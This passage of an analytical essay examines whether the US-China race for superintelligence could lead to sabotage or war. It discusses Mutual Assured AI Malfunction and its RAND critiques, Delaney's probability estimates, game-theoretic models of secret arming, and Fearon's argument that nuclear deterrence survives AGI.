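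In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to turn this fear into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly interfering with a training run or, at the extreme, by destroying data centres. Every state would expect this response, so none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would behave this way in any case, because they would be in danger whether the leading state controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

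RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised several objections to the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates the case against it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The main objection is that nobody could tell when to strike. A government can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI is likely to approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of them obviously the dangerous one. A government that struck too early could start a war over a project that threatened nobody, while one that waited too long might find its rival already strong enough to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

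Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The comparison with the Cold War is also misleading, because nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas sabotage deterrence requires that both sides can strike first and succeed. Hiding submarines therefore strengthens nuclear deterrence, since an attacker cannot destroy them, but hiding data centres weakens sabotage deterrence for the same reason.

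A second essay by Delaney, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, collects replies to the objection about timing. One is that threats can work without a clear red line. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility still restrains it. A government could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the line was and leave time to negotiate.

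Neither reply fully answers the objection if AI is hard to observe. NATO can see a Russian aircraft on radar, and Russia knows this. A government might not know that a secret training run was taking place, and its rival might not know whether the government had noticed. Small acts of sabotage send a message only if the victim recognises them. Engineers who found errors in a training run might blame a software fault, or the wrong country. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. A government might therefore find covert sabotage tempting because it sends no message.

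Delaney also estimates how likely the proposal is to work in practice, using the example of China trying to stop an American project:

- There is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
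- If it did, there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would refuse to back down. This differs from the chance of war, because the United States might refuse by moving its data centres underground rather than by retaliating. But if the estimates are roughly right, sabotage deterrence would fail dangerously in about two of every five cases in which China used it. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and there are no past cases to check them against.

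A more pessimistic model produces conflict without any uncertainty. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts by treating the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does. The two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. Better intelligence would not change the outcome of the basic game, because each country would choose sabotage even if it knew exactly what the other was doing. But if retaliation did enough harm to outweigh the benefit of sabotage, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

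Mazarr prefers a strategy in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, gather as much intelligence as they can and make their own systems hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. A country that could survive an attack on its AI would have less to fear from a rival it could not see clearly. But some measures that make AI resilient, such as dispersing and concealing data centres, would also make it harder for the rival to see what was going on.

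### Applying the model of secret arming

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack deters secret arming if the chance of detection is at least 1 − K / E, where K is the cost of the programme and E is the gain from it. With the earlier values of K = 0.1 and E = 0.4, this threshold is 75 percent.

AI would probably raise the chance of detection that a rival needs. A missile force earns no money, but a company can sell the same AI model to both the army and private customers, so the military part of the project may cost very little extra. If that extra cost, K, fell to 0.01, a rival would need a 97.5 percent chance of detecting the project. If AGI also doubled the gain to 0.8, the threshold would be almost 99 percent. Satellites can find most large data centres, but nobody has shown that outsiders can detect a secret AI model that reliably.

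Several of the assumptions that make AI look very dangerous in this model fit AI poorly. The model's rival does not know whether the target is arming, whereas the United States and China each know that the other is developing AI but not how far it has got. Bas and Coe's model, in which secrecy can delay a war, describes this better. Debs and Monteiro's result also requires that the threat of attack could persuade the target to give up. That seems less likely when the target's companies are making money from the same technology and expect their competitors to continue.

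The basic model also leaves out false alarms, which could be common in AI because of exaggerated claims and misleading test scores. Debs and Monteiro assume that an attack stops the project, but a copy of the AI could survive even if the data centre that produced it were destroyed. The attacker would gain some time while its rival replaced the chips, but Delaney defines success as a delay of only six months.

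The model's most important assumption is that a state considers war only if stopping the project is worth more to it than it would lose by fighting. If stopping the project is worth 0.4 to the rival and it would lose 0.9 in a war between two nuclear states, it will not start one, however suspicious it is. But if it would lose only 0.05 by launching a cyberattack with a one in four chance of working, it would launch one, because the expected benefit is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, twice the loss. The model therefore gives more reason to expect sabotage than war. The danger of war would come mainly from the victim's response, and from the attacker having misjudged how much it would lose as a result.

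### Why uncertainty might not lead to war

Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do that, a state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The rival could also build decoys, disconnect its weapons from computer networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, a country could move its submarines to a large inland lake such as Superior or Baikal.

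North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects the same to be true of a nuclear state without AGI facing one that has it, even if AGI brings enormous economic growth. If so, a nuclear power could fall behind in AI without putting its survival at risk, and would have much less reason to start a preventive war.

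Fearon's argument is strongest for large nuclear powers and for threats to their survival. A lead in AGI could still help a state seize less vital territory or, in Fearon's example, help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Some of the countermeasures would take time, and a race to restore secure nuclear forces could itself be dangerous. To protect nuclear communications, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, which makes the encryption less reassuring, although the printed codes do not depend on the same mathematics.

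A government could also attack because it wrongly believed that AGI would defeat its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks leaders would rarely gamble on a nuclear first strike except perhaps in an intense crisis, when each side feared that the other was about to launch. The missile gap is only weak evidence for his view, because Eisenhower did not believe the gap existed.

Uncertainty about AI can also make leaders more cautious. Fearon points out that if AI makes it easier to break into military computer systems, commanders will not know whether a rival has already broken into theirs, and may lose confidence in any complicated plan. If this uncertainty affected both sides about equally, it could be "a mild force for peace." It would not help if only one side had such AI and knew its own systems were safe. Bas and Schub's statistical results fit the more hopeful case, since they found less conflict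 when states were more uncertain about how a conflict would end.

Secrecy also makes targets harder to find. Suppose a rival has ten similar data centres, one of which is training a model, and stopping the training is worth 40 to an attacker. Each data centre it attacks brings expected losses of 6, mostly from the risk of retaliation. If the attacker knew which one to hit, it would gain 34. If it could not tell them apart, one strike would have a 10 percent chance of success, worth 4 on average, but would still bring expected losses of 6. Destroying all ten would bring expected losses of 60. The attacker might be much more frightened than if it could see what was happening, but no attack would be worth making. That would change if one strike could disable all ten, for example by cutting off their electricity.

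Much of a rival's AI may also look harmless. The reader who made this point to Delaney expected other governments to see even superintelligence as more like the growing military use of computers than a new kind of nuclear weapon. Another reader, who had spent some time studying the question, put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage below 10 percent, while Delaney put it above 50. This second reader thought most governments would also be sceptical, and would not see a rival's superintelligence as nearly enough reason for war.

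Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking support the sceptics for now. Chinese experts reportedly see AI as a gradual competition where wide use of the technology matters as much as having the best model. But an AI surprise comparable to Sputnik could suddenly change this by alarming a government that had been treating its rival's models as commercial products, especially if it then wondered what else it had missed.

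Delaney's opponents and supporters mostly argue about whether a decisive advantage is possible, but a government deciding whether to attack would also consider how likely it was to face one. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that uncertainty would make it easier for the United States to reassure its rivals. A government certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power would be very hard to reassure. But a real government might doubt that such power was possible, that the United States was about to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

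If a rival gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, it would put the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. The declining state in the earlier example attacked only if it thought the chance of a steep drop was above one in four. American promises could keep a rival below such a threshold without being completely convincing. They might only have to make the third possibility seem somewhat less likely.

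Patell and Guest acknowledge that a country's promises may mean little once it is much stronger, because it would gain more by breaking them and because its leaders or their aims may have changed. A threshold of one in four also depends on how much the rival stands to lose. Leaders who thought their country's survival was at stake might attack at odds far below one in eight, as Cheney's "one percent doctrine" would have recommended.
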